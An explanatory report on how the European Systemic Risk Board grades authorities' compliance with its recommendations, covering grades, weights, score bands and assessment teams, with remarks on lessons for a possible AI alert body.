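# How the European Systemic Risk Board grades responses to its recommendations, and what an AI alert body could take from it

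## The European Systemic Risk Board and the duty to act or explain

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), based in Frankfurt am Main, is the European Union body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. It warns public authorities about these risks and recommends what to do about them. It cannot order them to act, but an authority that receives a recommendation must either carry it out or explain why it did not. The ESRB then grades the response and, if the recommendation was public, publishes the grade.

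### The board and its organs

The ESRB came out of the financial crisis. In November 2008 the European Commission asked a group under the French central banker Jacques de Larosière how to strengthen financial supervision in Europe. The group reported in February 2009 and recommended, among other things, a body that would oversee risk across the whole system. The European Parliament and the Council created that body through *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010). Its job is macroprudential oversight, which means checking whether many banks that each look sound to an ordinary supervisor would fail in the same shock.

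The regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy of the Union or of a Member State, and the working of the internal market. One example is lending in foreign currency, on which the ESRB issued a recommendation in 2011. If a household has a mortgage in a foreign currency, its debt grows relative to its wages when the home currency falls. If thousands of households have borrowed this way, they get into trouble at the same time, and so do their banks.

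The General Board, chaired by the President of the European Central Bank (ECB), takes the ESRB's decisions. Under the current European Union regulation, it has 37 voting members. Each of the 27 Member States has one vote, held by the governor of its national central bank, though some may send another authority's representative instead. The other ten votes belong to the ECB's President and Vice-President, one representative of the Commission, the heads of the three European Supervisory Authorities (the EU agencies for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets), the chair and two vice-chairs of an Advisory Scientific Committee of outside experts, and the chair of the Advisory Technical Committee. National supervisors also attend, without a vote. The General Board needs two thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation, and the same majority to make one public.

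National authorities therefore sit on the board that adopts recommendations to them. To keep the two roles apart, the law requires members to act solely in the interest of the Union as a whole and bars them from taking instructions from any government. Even so, members are colleagues, which makes peer pressure a plausible tool and also gives outsiders some reason to wonder whether they grade each other leniently.

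The Advisory Technical Committee does the preparatory work. Every national central bank sends a representative, the supervisors of each Member State send another, and the ECB, the Commission, the three European agencies and a few other bodies also have seats. The responses to each recommendation are graded by an assessment team of experts, mostly from member authorities. Under the ESRB's *Handbook on the assessment of compliance with ESRB recommendations* (2016), the committee approves the members of each team and reviews their reports before the General Board decides on them.

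The Secretariat runs the ESRB's daily business, including sending out the reporting templates, collecting the answers and checking that the graders apply the method consistently. Its head, Francesco Mazzaferro, signed the *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2025* (2025), in which the General Board gave itself a lighter procedure for certain items that the technical committee has already discussed. The procedure covers a list of tasks from other EU laws, which does not include grading responses.

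### Article 17

Article 17 of the regulation requires each addressee, meaning an authority or institution to which the ESRB directs a recommendation, to report what it has done in response and to "substantiate any inaction". The addressee reports to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB. The ESRB then decides whether the addressee followed the recommendation and, if not, whether it gave "adequate justification". If it did neither, the ESRB informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European agencies, subject to confidentiality rules. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's Chair to present the finding, and the addressee may ask to join the discussion. The article does not provide for fines or orders.

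Under the regulation that the European Union adopted in 2010, addressees reported only to the ESRB and the Council. A 2019 amendment added the Parliament and the Commission. It also changed the wording of the duty. Addressees previously had to give "adequate justification" for inaction; they now have to "substantiate" it, and the ESRB still judges afterwards whether the justification is adequate. The new wording seems to have made little difference in practice. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026), published in June, still describes the duty in the older words.

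In July 2015 Mazzaferro wrote to the Council's Secretary-General, citing Article 17(2), and enclosed information on how addressees had followed up two recommendations, one on foreign-currency lending and one on banks' funding in US dollars. The Council of the European Union's *Follow-up to the ESRB Recommendations on lending in foreign currencies* (2015) contains the letter and passed the material on to the national delegations.

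Article 17 has two limits that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. First, it applies only to recommendations. The ESRB also issues warnings, which point to a risk without necessarily asking for a remedy. The ESRB has the task of monitoring what happens after a warning, but Article 17 does not oblige the recipient to answer one. Second, the possible addressees are all public bodies, so banks, insurers and other private firms are excluded. The addressees are the Union, Member States, the European agencies, national supervisors, the ECB in its role as bank supervisor, and the authorities that wind up failing banks.

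Article 2 of the regulation defines three terms, and adequate justification is not one of them. The legislators left the ESRB to decide which reasons are good enough.

### The parts of a recommendation

The ESRB grades responses to its recommendations, so the Handbook asks drafters to plan for grading as they write. They should set clear deadlines, attach templates in which addressees assess themselves, and say how much each request counts towards the final grade. Where necessary, they should also spell out compliance criteria, which are the actions an addressee must take to meet the aim. Where proportionality applies, they should explain how much less an addressee facing a small risk may do.

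A recommendation of December 2021 on cyberattacks shows the parts in a short form. The ESRB wanted financial authorities to build a common framework for coordinating their response to a major cyber incident, and split the work into recommendations A, B and C, with numbered sub-recommendations that it could grade separately. One of these, A(2), looks like this in the ESRB report of June 2026:

| Part | Meaning | Sub-recommendation A(2) |
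|---|---|---|
| Addressees | Who must respond | The three European Supervisory Authorities |
| Request | What the ESRB asks for | A mapping and analysis of the legal and operational obstacles to the framework |
| Compliance criteria | What counts as meeting the aim | Formal ones only: consult the ECB and the ESRB, do the mapping, do the analysis |
| Deadline | When the report is due | 16 July 2025 |

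The three authorities delivered a joint report on time. The assessment team rated it "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, because the analysis was rather general and lacked depth.

The assessment team had some difficulty with the third row of the table. It noted that the annex to the recommendation gave specific criteria for the neighbouring request, A(1), but only formal requirements for A(2). The team used the implementation criteria in another part of the recommendation as a guide to write its own standards for how good a mapping had to be. The Handbook allows this, and a team may even amend the criteria if the technical committee and the General Board approve. But addressees are better off when they can read in advance what the graders will look for, and here they could read only part of it.

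Drafters can also rule out an excuse in advance. The 2011 recommendation on foreign-currency lending let authorities argue, for most of its seven sub-recommendations, that such loans were too rare in their country to justify new rules, but it ruled out that argument for two of them. One of the two concerned informing borrowers of the risks. The ESRB (2013) explained in its follow-up report that it wanted this protection in place before the loans became a problem.

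### Why the ESRB grades

The Handbook explains that the ESRB has no formal enforcement powers, so it relies on peer pressure and on telling the public how far each addressee has complied. Legislators expressed the same idea more cautiously in the recitals to the 2010 regulation, where they noted that public disclosure can help to foster compliance "in certain circumstances".

Publishing replies without grades would put little pressure on anyone. If the ESRB posted 27 replies from 27 countries, each would be long and describe a different legal system, and few people would read them all. Grades make the replies comparable. The follow-up report on foreign-currency lending has a table with a row for each Member State, a column for each sub-recommendation and a grade in every cell, so a finance minister or a journalist can find a country's weak spots in a few seconds. The ESRB also has to grade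 consistently, because two authorities that sent similar answers can check whether they got similar grades.

This pressure has limits. The General Board decides case by case whether to make a recommendation public, and the ESRB publishes its summary compliance report, with the grades and the reasons for them, only for public recommendations. For the others, it informs only certain institutions, in confidence. An addressee of a public recommendation may also publish its own views in reply, and so contest a poor grade. An authority may also accept a poor grade if it expects more trouble from its own banks or parliament than from its ESRB colleagues.

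### From the first Handbook to the second

The ESRB issued its first recommendations before it had a written method for grading the answers. In 2013 a high-level group reviewed its work, and the action points in the group's report, which the ESRB (2013) published, included a communication strategy "to ensure compliance with its recommendations". The General Board approved a first Handbook in April of that year. A notice by the news service MLex, MLex's *Handbook on the follow-up to ESRB recommendations* (2013), dates the official statement to 8 July and describes the purpose as putting more force behind the ESRB's suggestions. (MLex called the suggestions binding, which they are not.)

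Assessors first used the new method in the follow-up report on foreign-currency lending, which the ESRB published in November 2013. Member States had to send their answers by 30 December 2012, almost four months before the General Board approved the rules for grading them, although the assessors collected more information the following July. They graded 12 of the 27 countries fully compliant, 14 largely compliant and one, Bulgaria, partially compliant.

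The ESRB did not take these results as proof that its recommendation worked. Credit was scarce after the crisis and few people were borrowing in foreign currency, which authorities repeatedly cited to justify inaction. The ESRB proposed repeating the assessment once lending had recovered. It also found that its sub-recommendation on sharing information between supervisors had worked only in part, and attributed much of this to the complicated way it had designed that sub-recommendation. Only Belgium and Denmark received a negative grade on it, for inaction they had not sufficiently explained, and the assessors left failures on this point out of the overall result. They otherwise used some discretion in setting the overall result, and generally gave more weight to a country's weakest areas.

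A second follow-up report (ESRB, 2014) covered a recommendation on the powers of national macroprudential authorities. The revised Handbook later used the report's table of standards, which set out what kind of answer would earn which grade, as the model.

The revised Handbook appeared in April 2016. It kept the grades that assessors had used in 2013, five for action and two for inaction, including one for a justified refusal. The most notable change was that the ESRB now wanted the weight of each request fixed in advance, preferably in the recommendation itself, and the overall grade calculated from those weights, which leaves much less room for discretion. The Handbook also follows a recommendation through four phases, from drafting and preparation to assessment and communication, so that the people who write a request think about how the reply will be graded. Its title refers to "assessment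 of compliance" instead of "follow-up".

The ESRB still uses the Handbook of April 2016. The team that graded the cyber sub-recommendation in the June 2026 report worked from it.

### A reason or an excuse

An authority may have a good reason not to act on a recommendation. For example, rules on foreign-currency loans achieve little in a country where nobody takes out such loans. Another authority may give almost the same explanation because it doesn't want to annoy its banks. The ESRB cannot compel either authority to act, and it relies mainly on what they report about themselves. It has to distinguish the two cases from written explanations, in a way that both authorities and their counterparts in 25 other countries will accept as fair.

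An AI alert body has the same problem if it can only issue warnings. Here the term means a group of experts who can warn an authority or a developer about a risk from an AI model. The developer may reply that the risk does not arise in its model, or that the experts misread a test, and it may be right. If the experts count every refusal as a failure, they push developers to act on the experts' own mistakes. If they accept every reply that sounds reasonable, developers can ignore an alert just by writing a letter. The ESRB has been sorting replies of this kind since 2013, with the advantage that it addresses public authorities, many of which are represented on its own board. Without enforcement powers, how does it tell a good reason for inaction from an excuse, and would its method still work on a company?

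## How a response is measured and scored

The assessment team works mainly from the self-assessment template that each addressee fills in, though it may also draw on other sources.

### The self-assessment template

In June 2019 the ESRB issued recommendations to six countries whose housing markets it considered vulnerable, including the Netherlands. One part of the Dutch recommendation asked the authorities to activate capital-based measures, which make banks hold more capital against mortgages to absorb losses if house prices fall. The authorities had until 31 October 2021 to report. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, sent back a completed form titled *Follow-up to the Recommendation ESRB/2019/7 on medium-term vulnerabilities* (2021).

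In the first field, the addressee describes what it did. The central bank answered that it would impose a floor on mortgage risk weights from January 2022. A risk weight determines how much capital a bank needs for a loan. Some banks calculate their own weights with internal models, and a floor prevents them from using very low ones. The next field is a timeline. The central bank had announced the floor in October 2019, put it off in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and decided in June 2021 not to postpone it again.

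The next five fields each cover one compliance criterion in the recommendation. On proportionality, the central bank estimated that banks would have to hold around €5 billion more capital and called the measure proportionate to its aim. On calibration, it set a weight of 12% on the part of a loan up to 55% of the home's value and 45% on the rest, so a loan for the full value gets an average weight of 26.85%. It also had to assess the housing market, and reported that prices had risen by almost 8% a year for three years and were higher relative to incomes than at the 2008 peak.

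The addressee then grades its own compliance, and the central bank chose "fully compliant". In the last main field, the addressee justifies any inaction, delay or departure from the request and states whether it considers its explanation sufficient. The central bank wrote "Not applicable" there, although the floor took effect more than a year later than first planned. It had explained the delay under the timeline. It also left blank the part about a lower legal limit on mortgages relative to home value. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) returned its own copy of the form with the same date.

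An addressee has little reason to give itself a low grade, so the assessors learn more from the fields on the criteria, where it must give figures and dates that they can check. Sometimes they can also compare two addressees' forms. In January 2026 the ESRB published its assessment of a 2019 recommendation on sharing information about banks' foreign branches. Several authorities reported sending information to the country where a branch operated, but the authority there had not mentioned receiving any. When the assessors asked, in most cases the receiving authority confirmed the exchange but explained that it had used the information to supervise an individual bank, which the recommendation did not cover. The assessors therefore left these exchanges out.

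The team could only do this because two addressees had described the same event. It also had to chase the forms itself, because six of the 31 authorities had sent nothing when it started work and some of the forms it had received lacked critical information.

### Seven grades

The assessment team gives each sub-recommendation one of seven grades, and each grade has a number so that the team can combine the grades later. The ESRB defines the grades in its Handbook as follows.

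| Grade | Value | When an addressee gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant (FC) | 1 | It meets the requirements entirely |
| Largely compliant (LC) | 0.75 | It meets almost all of them, and only negligible ones remain |
| Partially compliant (PC) | 0.5 | It meets the most important ones, but with deficiencies |
| Materially non-compliant (MN) | 0.25 | It meets the requirements to a degree, which leaves a significant deficiency |
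| Non-compliant (NC) | 0 | It meets almost none of them, even if it has taken some steps |
| Sufficiently explained (SE) | 1 | It did not act, but gave a complete and well-reasoned explanation |
| Insufficiently explained (IE) | 0 | It did not act, and its explanation does not justify this |

An accepted explanation (SE) scores the same as full compliance (FC) because Article 17 lets an addressee either act or justify its inaction. If the ESRB gave SE a lower value, a country where nobody borrows in foreign currency would lose points for not writing rules it does not need. In the colour-coded tables, FC, LC and SE are positive grades, PC is the middle grade, and the other three are negative.

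Assessment teams have since applied the SE grade more broadly. In the two reports on the cyber framework, it also covers a late report if the addressee had a good reason for the delay. The January 2026 team applied it to any justified departure from the recommendation.

Teams also differ in how they use NC and IE. In January 2026 the standard on banking guidelines reserved NC for an addressee that neither acted nor gave reasons, and IE for one that did not return the form. In June 2026 the team gave an IE to an addressee that had done nothing and given no reasons. Both grades are worth 0, so the difference does not affect scores. But someone who sees only the letters cannot tell whether an authority ignored the ESRB or sent an explanation that the team rejected.

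The values are a convention. The ESRB ranked five kinds of response and spaced them evenly, but it has not shown that meeting the most important requirements is worth exactly half as much as meeting all of them. An overall score of 0.775, for example, is a weighted combination of a few rough judgements, so it is less precise than it looks.

### From criteria to standards

Compliance criteria specify what an addressee must do, but not how much credit it should get for partial compliance. The assessment team defines this in the implementation standards, a table describing the response that would earn each grade.

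Some standards can be graded mostly by counting. One request in the January 2026 assessment asked the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, for guidelines. The assessment team listed four things the guidelines should contain: a minimum list of information to exchange, reporting formats, principles for effective exchange, and a template agreement between authorities. All four would earn FC, three LC, two PC, and the minimum list alone MN. Two graders working separately would almost always give the same grade.

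Assessment teams can still make mistakes in these standards. A neighbouring request required the European Commission to examine five aspects of EU law. The standards for largely compliant (LC) and partially compliant (PC) both describe an assessment that covered "only four" of the five. The PC standard presumably should have said three. The overlap did not affect the result because the Commission was graded fully compliant (FC).

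Other requests call for judgement. In June 2026 the ESRB needed standards for grading the joint report on obstacles to the cyber framework. To be graded fully compliant (FC), the three European Supervisory Authorities had to have "engaged in substantial analysis" of the obstacles, including their consequences and the benefits of removing them. The grade is largely compliant (LC) if the report describes the obstacles clearly but "lacks the extra depth and detail" that the authorities could have supplied at that stage. The standards don't define how much depth is enough, so the graders have to decide.

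Standards also reflect priorities. *Implementation standards for country-specific Recommendations* (2022) sets out the grading tables for the ESRB's 2019 housing recommendations. Denmark had to consider tighter capital rules for its banks. An authority that tightened the rules without first making a proper assessment would be graded partially compliant (PC), worth 0.5. One that had made the assessment but was still deciding whether to act would be graded materially non-compliant (MN), worth 0.25. The assessors gave more credit for acting than for completing the analysis, which is defensible for a body worried about house prices. A body that mostly warned about uncertain risks might well give more credit for the analysis.

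### Writing the standards after reading the responses

Assessors draft the standards only after they have read the responses and roughly estimated how far each addressee has complied. Under the Handbook, they do this in a "pre-assessment", in which they also look for gaps and contradictions in the forms, identify the factors that the standards should take into account, and draft reasons for each level of compliance. They then agree on the method and start the main assessment.

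This order makes sense because drafters cannot foresee every legal system in which a recommendation will apply, and addressees often read a request differently from how its drafters meant it. One example is the August 2024 assessment of a 2015 recommendation on reciprocity. Under reciprocity, if one country raises capital requirements for mortgages on its homes, other countries apply the same requirement to their own banks' lending there. The ESRB asked authorities to notify it when they reciprocated a measure, but the wording left unclear whether they also had to notify it when they decided not to. The assessors thought they should, but did not penalise authorities that had stayed silent if they had justified the decision in their regular report. If the team had fixed its standards before reading the replies, it might have penalised authorities for an ambiguity that the ESRB had created.

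Reading the responses before setting the standards also helps graders distinguish between responses that differ in practice, because a standard that everyone or no one meets does not separate them.

The main objection to setting the standard after the responses arrive is that addressees cannot aim at it. They have the compliance criteria, if the drafters wrote any, but not the table that turns their actions into a grade. This order also makes it easy for assessors to fit the standard to the result they want. If they think a friendly authority deserves LC, they can describe its response in the LC row. This can happen without bad faith, because people who have just read a report will naturally describe its faults when they define a slightly deficient one.

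The June 2026 assessment gives some grounds for this worry. The LC row refers to missing "depth and detail", and the team judged that the actual report lacked "depth and insight". The FC row refers to "hurdles", which the team discussed at length when it reviewed the joint report, because it thought that the authorities had found hurdles where the recommendation asked for impediments. The resemblance suggests that the team wrote the table with this report in mind, as the Handbook permits, but does not prove that the grade came first.

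The case for reading responses before setting the standards was also weaker here than usual. The ESRB presents its standards as a way to treat addressees equally, which is a real concern when there are 31 authorities. The cyber assessment had one joint response and no other response to compare it with. A grade for a single response is meaningful only if the standards were set beforehand. This would apply to many of an AI alert body's alerts, which would go to one developer about one model.

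The ESRB's General Board approves the standards as a safeguard, but only when it approves the finished report, so it sees the standards and the grades together. The ESRB's better safeguard is to reuse old standards. The January 2026 team graded the national authorities with a table that an earlier team had written for an interim assessment, which the ESRB published in October 2021. The authorities' final reports were due at the end of 2024, so they had about three years to study how the ESRB had first graded them. The August 2024 team also kept its predecessors' criteria, since the recommendation contained none.

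A grade can change even when the criteria are reused. The European Supervisory Authorities received a grade of fully compliant (FC) for their interim report on sub-recommendation A(1), which asked them to start building the cyber framework. In the ESRB's *Compliance report on sub-recommendation A(1)* (2025), they received only largely compliant (LC) for their final report. The assessors expected the criteria "to be fully met at this point", so the authorities had to do more to get the same grade. Raising the standard in this way is reasonable for a project with stages, provided that the addressees know about it.

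### Weights and proportionality

Some requests matter more than others, so each has a weight. The assessment team sets the weights if the drafters of the recommendation have not done so. In the assessments of August 2024, January 2026 and June 2026, the teams set the weights, sometimes reusing those from an earlier round.

The January 2026 team put two thirds of the weight on exchanging information about branches and one third on signing agreements to do so, because the agreements were only a means to the exchange. For the European Banking Authority, it gave 70% to issuing guidelines and 30% to monitoring how well the exchange worked. These weights can decide a grade. If the agency had fully complied with the request for guidelines and ignored the one for monitoring, it would have scored 0.70, which is largely compliant (LC). If it had done the reverse, it would have scored 0.30, which is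 materially non-compliant (MN). With equal weights, it would have scored 0.50 in both cases, which is partially compliant (PC).

Graders apply proportionality when deciding what to expect of each addressee. According to the Handbook, they should consider how large the targeted risk is in the addressee's country, and may also consider the addressee's legal powers. The August 2024 team, for example, expected a thorough study of cross-border effects if a measure was likely to have large ones, and a lighter study otherwise, unless EU law already required a full one.

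The assessors of the 2019 housing recommendations used a different method and graded proportionality separately, alongside the content of the measure and the reporting. Their criteria for proportionality are rather awkward. FC requires "no evidence" that the addressee acted disproportionately, and LC requires "no clear evidence" of it. For SE, PC and MN, the assessors noted that they were unlikely to use those grades for proportionality. It seems easier to judge whether a measure was strong enough for the risk than to grade proportionality separately.

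### Four steps to one grade

Once the standards and weights are in place, the team turns the separate grades into one. The Handbook sets out four steps:

1. The assessors grade each sub-recommendation against the standards and convert the grade into its number.
2. They multiply each number by the weight of its sub-recommendation and add up the results, which gives a score for each recommendation.
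3. They do the same with the weights of the recommendations, which gives one overall score.
4. They look up the overall score in a table of bands and read off the overall grade.

The Handbook uses the example of an imaginary authority that answers a recommendation in three parts, A, B and C. Part A carries half the weight, and B and C carry a quarter each.

| Part | Separate grades and their weights | Calculation | Score |
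|---|---|---|---|
| A | LC on A(1) and FC on A(2), weighted equally | 0.5 × (0.75 + 1) | 0.875 |
| B | PC on B(1), SE on B(2) and MN on B(3), with a third of the weight each | 0.33 × (0.5 + 1 + 0.25) | 0.57 |
| C | LC on C(1), with three quarters of the weight, and FC on C(2), with one quarter | 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 | 0.8125 |

The overall score is therefore:

0.875 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.25 + 0.8125 × 0.25 = 0.78

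In the Handbook's bands, LC runs from 0.65 up to 0.9, so the authority is largely compliant. (The figure of 0.57 comes from rounding one third to 0.33 and dropping the last decimals of the result. Exact thirds give 0.583 for B and 0.79 overall, which is still LC.)

The same authority then appears in a table with five other fictitious ones, and three of the six rows contain mistakes. C(1) carries 75% of the weight of part C, so the second, fifth and sixth authorities should score 0.6875, 0.875 and 0.6875 for C, but the table gives 0.625 for all three. The second authority's score for B should also be 0.75, not 0.667. These corrections raise the second authority's total from 0.71 to 0.73 and the fifth's from 0.41 to 0.43. The sixth's printed total of 0.63 is already correct, and no overall grade changes. But anyone who recalculates the fifth authority's total from the printed scores for A,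 B and C will get 0.36, which would lower its grade from PC to MN. Readers can find these mistakes because the ESRB prints the grades and weights next to each other, and an addressee can check its own result in the same way.

The June 2026 cyber assessment had only one sub-recommendation, so the team split the grade between the content of the report (90%) and the reporting (10%). The authorities got LC for content and, because they delivered on time, FC for reporting. Their score was 0.75 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.775, or largely compliant overall. The August 2025 team used the same weights and reached the same overall grade.

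With these weights, the reporting grade has almost no influence on the overall grade. A report graded LC for content scores between 0.675 and 0.775 depending on its reporting grade, so it stays in the LC band. Reports graded PC, MN or NC for content also stay in their bands. The one doubtful case is a report graded FC for content that arrives late without a good excuse. It scores exactly 0.90, which falls in both the FC and LC bands in the June 2026 table but is FC in the Handbook's own bands. The ESRB can still penalise lateness more severely, because the Handbook allows it to lower an addressee's grade, or treat the addressee as non-compliant, if the delay prevents a proper assessment.

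### Requests that do not apply

A request may not apply to an addressee. In the 2015 reciprocity recommendation, for example, some requests concern how an authority should reciprocate another country's measure, and these may be irrelevant to one that did not reciprocate. The August 2024 team therefore added an eighth grade, "not applicable" (NA), which has no number. They reasoned that a 0 would be unfair to the addressee and a 1 would be unfair to everyone else.

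When a sub-recommendation did not apply, the assessors left it out of the average and shared its weight among the others in proportion to their weights. One part of the recommendation had three sub-recommendations, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the second did not apply, the assessors divided the other two weights by their sum, 0.7, which gave 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 0.14.

This is stricter than it may seem, because the Handbook allows SE when a request targets a risk that does not affect the addressee, and that can raise the addressee's overall grade. Suppose an authority gets PC on the first and third of these requests, and the second has no bearing on it. With SE on the second request, it scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65, just enough for LC. With NA, it scores 0.5, which is PC.

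NA could become an easy way to avoid a grade, so the team limited it to five requests and said when each might not apply. The team did not give NA every time a power went unused. For example, the ECB can impose higher capital buffers on banks than national authorities do, but it had not done so during the period under review, and the team graded it SE. It is hard to tell a request that does not apply from a justified decision not to act, so different teams are likely to grade such cases differently.

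For countries that had introduced several measures, the same team graded each measure and took a simple average for each request. Assessors could adjust a score that was "mostly driven" by a measure of little importance to the recommendation. Such a power is useful because averages can produce silly results, and the team handled it well by stating the condition for its use and reporting that "no such case arose". The power is therefore untested, and if assessors had used it to raise a colleague's grade, outsiders would have wanted to see the reasons and the unadjusted score.

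### How much depends on the cut-off

The last step, converting the score into a grade, is the least visible and can change the result. The values of the five grades for action are 0.25 apart, and the Handbook puts each cut-off 0.025 above the midpoint between adjacent grades. For example, the midpoint between PC and LC is 0.625, but LC starts at 0.65. The conversion therefore mostly rounds a score to the nearest grade, but a score just above a midpoint gets the lower grade. Teams have not all used the same cut-offs.

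| Overall grade | Handbook, April 2016 | January 2026 report | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.9 to 1 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| LC | 0.65 to below 0.9 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| PC | 0.4 to below 0.65 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| MN | 0.158 to below 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.39 | 0.158 to 0.40 |
| NC | 0 to below 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.158 |
| SE | 0.65 to 1 | 0.65 to 1.00 | no band |
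| IE | 0 to below 0.65 | 0.00 to 0.64 | no band |

The 0.158 in the Handbook is probably a misprint for 0.15. The 2025 and 2026 cyber teams kept the 0.158 figure. They also raised the lower bound of the largely compliant (LC) grade from 0.65 to 0.67, without giving a reason in their methodology chapters.

A difference of two hundredths of a point can change a grade, because thirds are common weights and two thirds is 0.667. Suppose an authority takes no action on either part of the recommendation on bank branches. If the team accepts its explanation for the part that carries two thirds of the weight and rejects its explanation for the other, it scores 0.667. That score is largely compliant under the January 2026 bands and partially compliant under the June 2026 bands. The June table has no rule on rounding, however, and if the graders round the score to 0.67, it is largely compliant under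 the June bands too.

The Handbook has separate bands for inaction, in which "sufficiently explained" (SE) starts at 0.65. An authority that did nothing would naturally be graded on these bands, and it would get SE overall even if the team had rejected one of its two explanations. The January 2026 team prevented this with a footnote that allows an overall SE only if the addressee has SE on every sub-recommendation. In August 2024 the team went further and, in principle, used only the grades for action in the final result.

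Both rules prevent an addressee from hiding a rejected excuse behind an accepted one, but they also produce an odd label. Under the January rule, the imaginary authority is "largely compliant" with a recommendation on which it never acted. The rule also affects authorities with no rejected explanations. Of the 31 authorities in the January 2026 assessment, 28 were fully compliant overall, and 24 of those were graded SE on actual exchanges of information, which carried two thirds of the weight. These 24 had signed or joined agreements to exchange information and had explained why they had not needed to use them for macroprudential purposes. Even the European Banking Authority was graded fully compliant, although it had not issued the guidelines that the ESRB had asked for.

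### What an average hides

A weighted average lets a high score on one element offset a low score on another. In the Handbook's worked example, the team accepted the authority's explanation on B(2). If it had rejected the explanation, the value for B(2) would have dropped from 1 to 0, the score for B from 0.57 to 0.25, and the overall score from 0.78 to 0.70. The authority would still have been graded largely compliant, so the overall grade alone would not show whether the ESRB had accepted the explanation.

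The 2013 assessors of foreign-currency lending partly avoided this problem by giving more weight to a country's weakest areas, though this made the result less predictable. Another remedy would be a rule that an addressee graded NC or IE on a crucial request cannot get a positive overall grade, whatever it did elsewhere. The Handbook has no such rule. The weights partly serve the same purpose, since a zero on a request with 90% of the weight ensures a low overall grade, but they work poorly when a recommendation has many parts, each with a small weight.

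The ESRB uses the grades for individual sub-recommendations, not the overall grade, to find weak spots. In January 2026, a grade of partially compliant (PC) or worse on a single sub-recommendation was enough for the team to ask the addressee for more information. The published tables also show the grade for each sub-recommendation next to the final one.

A single grade makes it quick to compare many addressees, and it can show change over time if the standards, weights and cut-offs stay the same between rounds. It helps much less when there is only one response. In June 2026, for example, the European Supervisory Authorities could learn little from the grade "largely compliant", and more from the assessors' comments that their report was too theoretical, that several of its hurdles overlapped, and that it needed more detail on how authorities would share information.

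## Who does the grading, and how addressees can contest it

Central bankers and supervisors grade each other's responses to ESRB recommendations. They do this in addition to their ordinary jobs, and most work for an institution in a country that is also being graded.

### Forming the team

When an assessment starts, the ESRB asks for staff from the institutions that drafted the recommendation and from any other interested members. Under the ESRB's Handbook, the people who drafted a recommendation should ideally also assess the responses, and the institution that chaired the drafting should provide the chair if possible. The Advisory Technical Committee appoints the chair and approves the team's members. Their employers have to give them enough time for the work and replace anyone who cannot finish it. The ESRB may use outside consultants only in exceptional circumstances.

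Drafters make useful assessors because they know what an unclear sentence was meant to achieve, but they are to some extent judging their own work. A recommendation looks successful if most addressees get good grades, so drafters have a reason to grade generously. They also want authorities to take the recommendation seriously, so they may be harder on a thin response than someone who had no part in writing it. It is hard to say which motive is stronger.

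The teams are small. Anna Dobrzańska of Narodowy Bank Polski, the Polish central bank, chaired the team behind the ESRB's January 2026 report on bank branches. Her four colleagues came from the central banks of Greece, Norway, Croatia and Portugal, and three members of the Secretariat supported them. The five graded 33 addressees, including the authorities of all their own countries.

| Report | Assessors | How they divided the work | Responses due | Months to publication |
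|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, reciprocity | 7 | Two assessors graded each addressee separately | July 2023 | 13 |
| August 2025, cyber framework | 6 | Two groups each took half the criteria, then swapped | July 2024 | 13 |
| January 2026, bank branches | 5 | One assessor graded, another reviewed | December 2024 (national authorities) | 13 |
| June 2026, obstacles to the cyber framework | 4 | All four graded together | July 2025 | 11 |

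The same institutions and people recur across assessment teams. The Polish, Croatian and Portuguese central banks had assessors on both the August 2024 and the January 2026 teams. All four assessors in June 2026 had worked on the August 2025 report. Their chair in both years, Jari Friebel of the Deutsche Bundesbank, had supported the August 2024 team as a member of the Secretariat. Experienced assessors are more likely to treat similar cases alike, but they also bring habits from earlier assessments.

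### Four safeguards

The most important safeguard is the conflict-of-interest rule, which bars assessors from grading their own Member State or the institution they work for.

The Handbook also requires a "four-eyes review", in which at least two assessors look at each addressee. It then asks teams to grade in two directions. An assessor working by addressee grades a few countries on every request, which shows how the parts of a national system fit together. An assessor working by recommendation grades every country on one request, which makes it easier to notice similar answers with different grades. Finally, the whole report gets a consistency review. Assessors who did not do the main grading carry it out if the team has enough people, and the Secretariat usually does so if the team has graded in both directions.

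Teams have simplified this scheme. In August 2024 one assessor graded an addressee on all the recommendations. A second assessor, who had not worked on that addressee, then assessed it independently, and the two discussed any differences until they agreed. In January 2026 each assessor graded about seven addressees and a colleague reviewed the grades. The whole team discussed any disagreement, and the reviewers also checked that the grades were consistent with each other.

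The August 2024 method is the stronger of the two, because people who start by reading a colleague's grade and reasons are more likely to agree with that colleague than people who start from the addressee's form. The June 2026 team moved even further from independent grading. Its four members graded the single joint response together, and the ESRB counted this as a four-eyes review. At least two people did look at the response, but nobody had to reach a view before hearing the others.

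A consistency review can also miss errors. The ESRB's August 2024 report gives Finland two different grades for C(1), the request to reciprocate other countries' measures. Finland is fully compliant (FC) in the table for all countries and largely compliant (LC) in the table of its own results. Its overall score is 0.95 with FC, which gives the published overall grade of fully compliant, but 0.89 with LC, which would lower that grade to largely compliant. The published overall grade is probably right, because Finland's grades on the eight individual measures average 0.94, but a reader of the Finnish table alone would conclude that the ESRB had been too lenient.

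The conflict rule works less well for joint projects. The recommendation on cyberattacks asked the three European Supervisory Authorities to build the framework together with the ECB, the ESRB and national authorities, but only the three agencies received a grade. The six assessors in the ESRB's August 2025 report came from the ECB and from German, Irish and French authorities, so most or all of them worked for institutions that had to help make the framework succeed. They followed the rule, since none of them graded their own employer. They criticised the agencies for saying too little about the role of national authorities, and noted that those authorities shared responsibility for the result. An outside assessor might also have asked whether the national authorities had done their part.

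### The remedial dialogue

Assessors can contact an addressee whenever a gap in its form prevents them from grading its response. Every addressee with a provisional grade of partially compliant (PC) or lower, or of insufficiently explained (IE), must also get a chance to send more information before the grade becomes final, a step called the remedial dialogue. The assessors may then change the grade, but don't have to.

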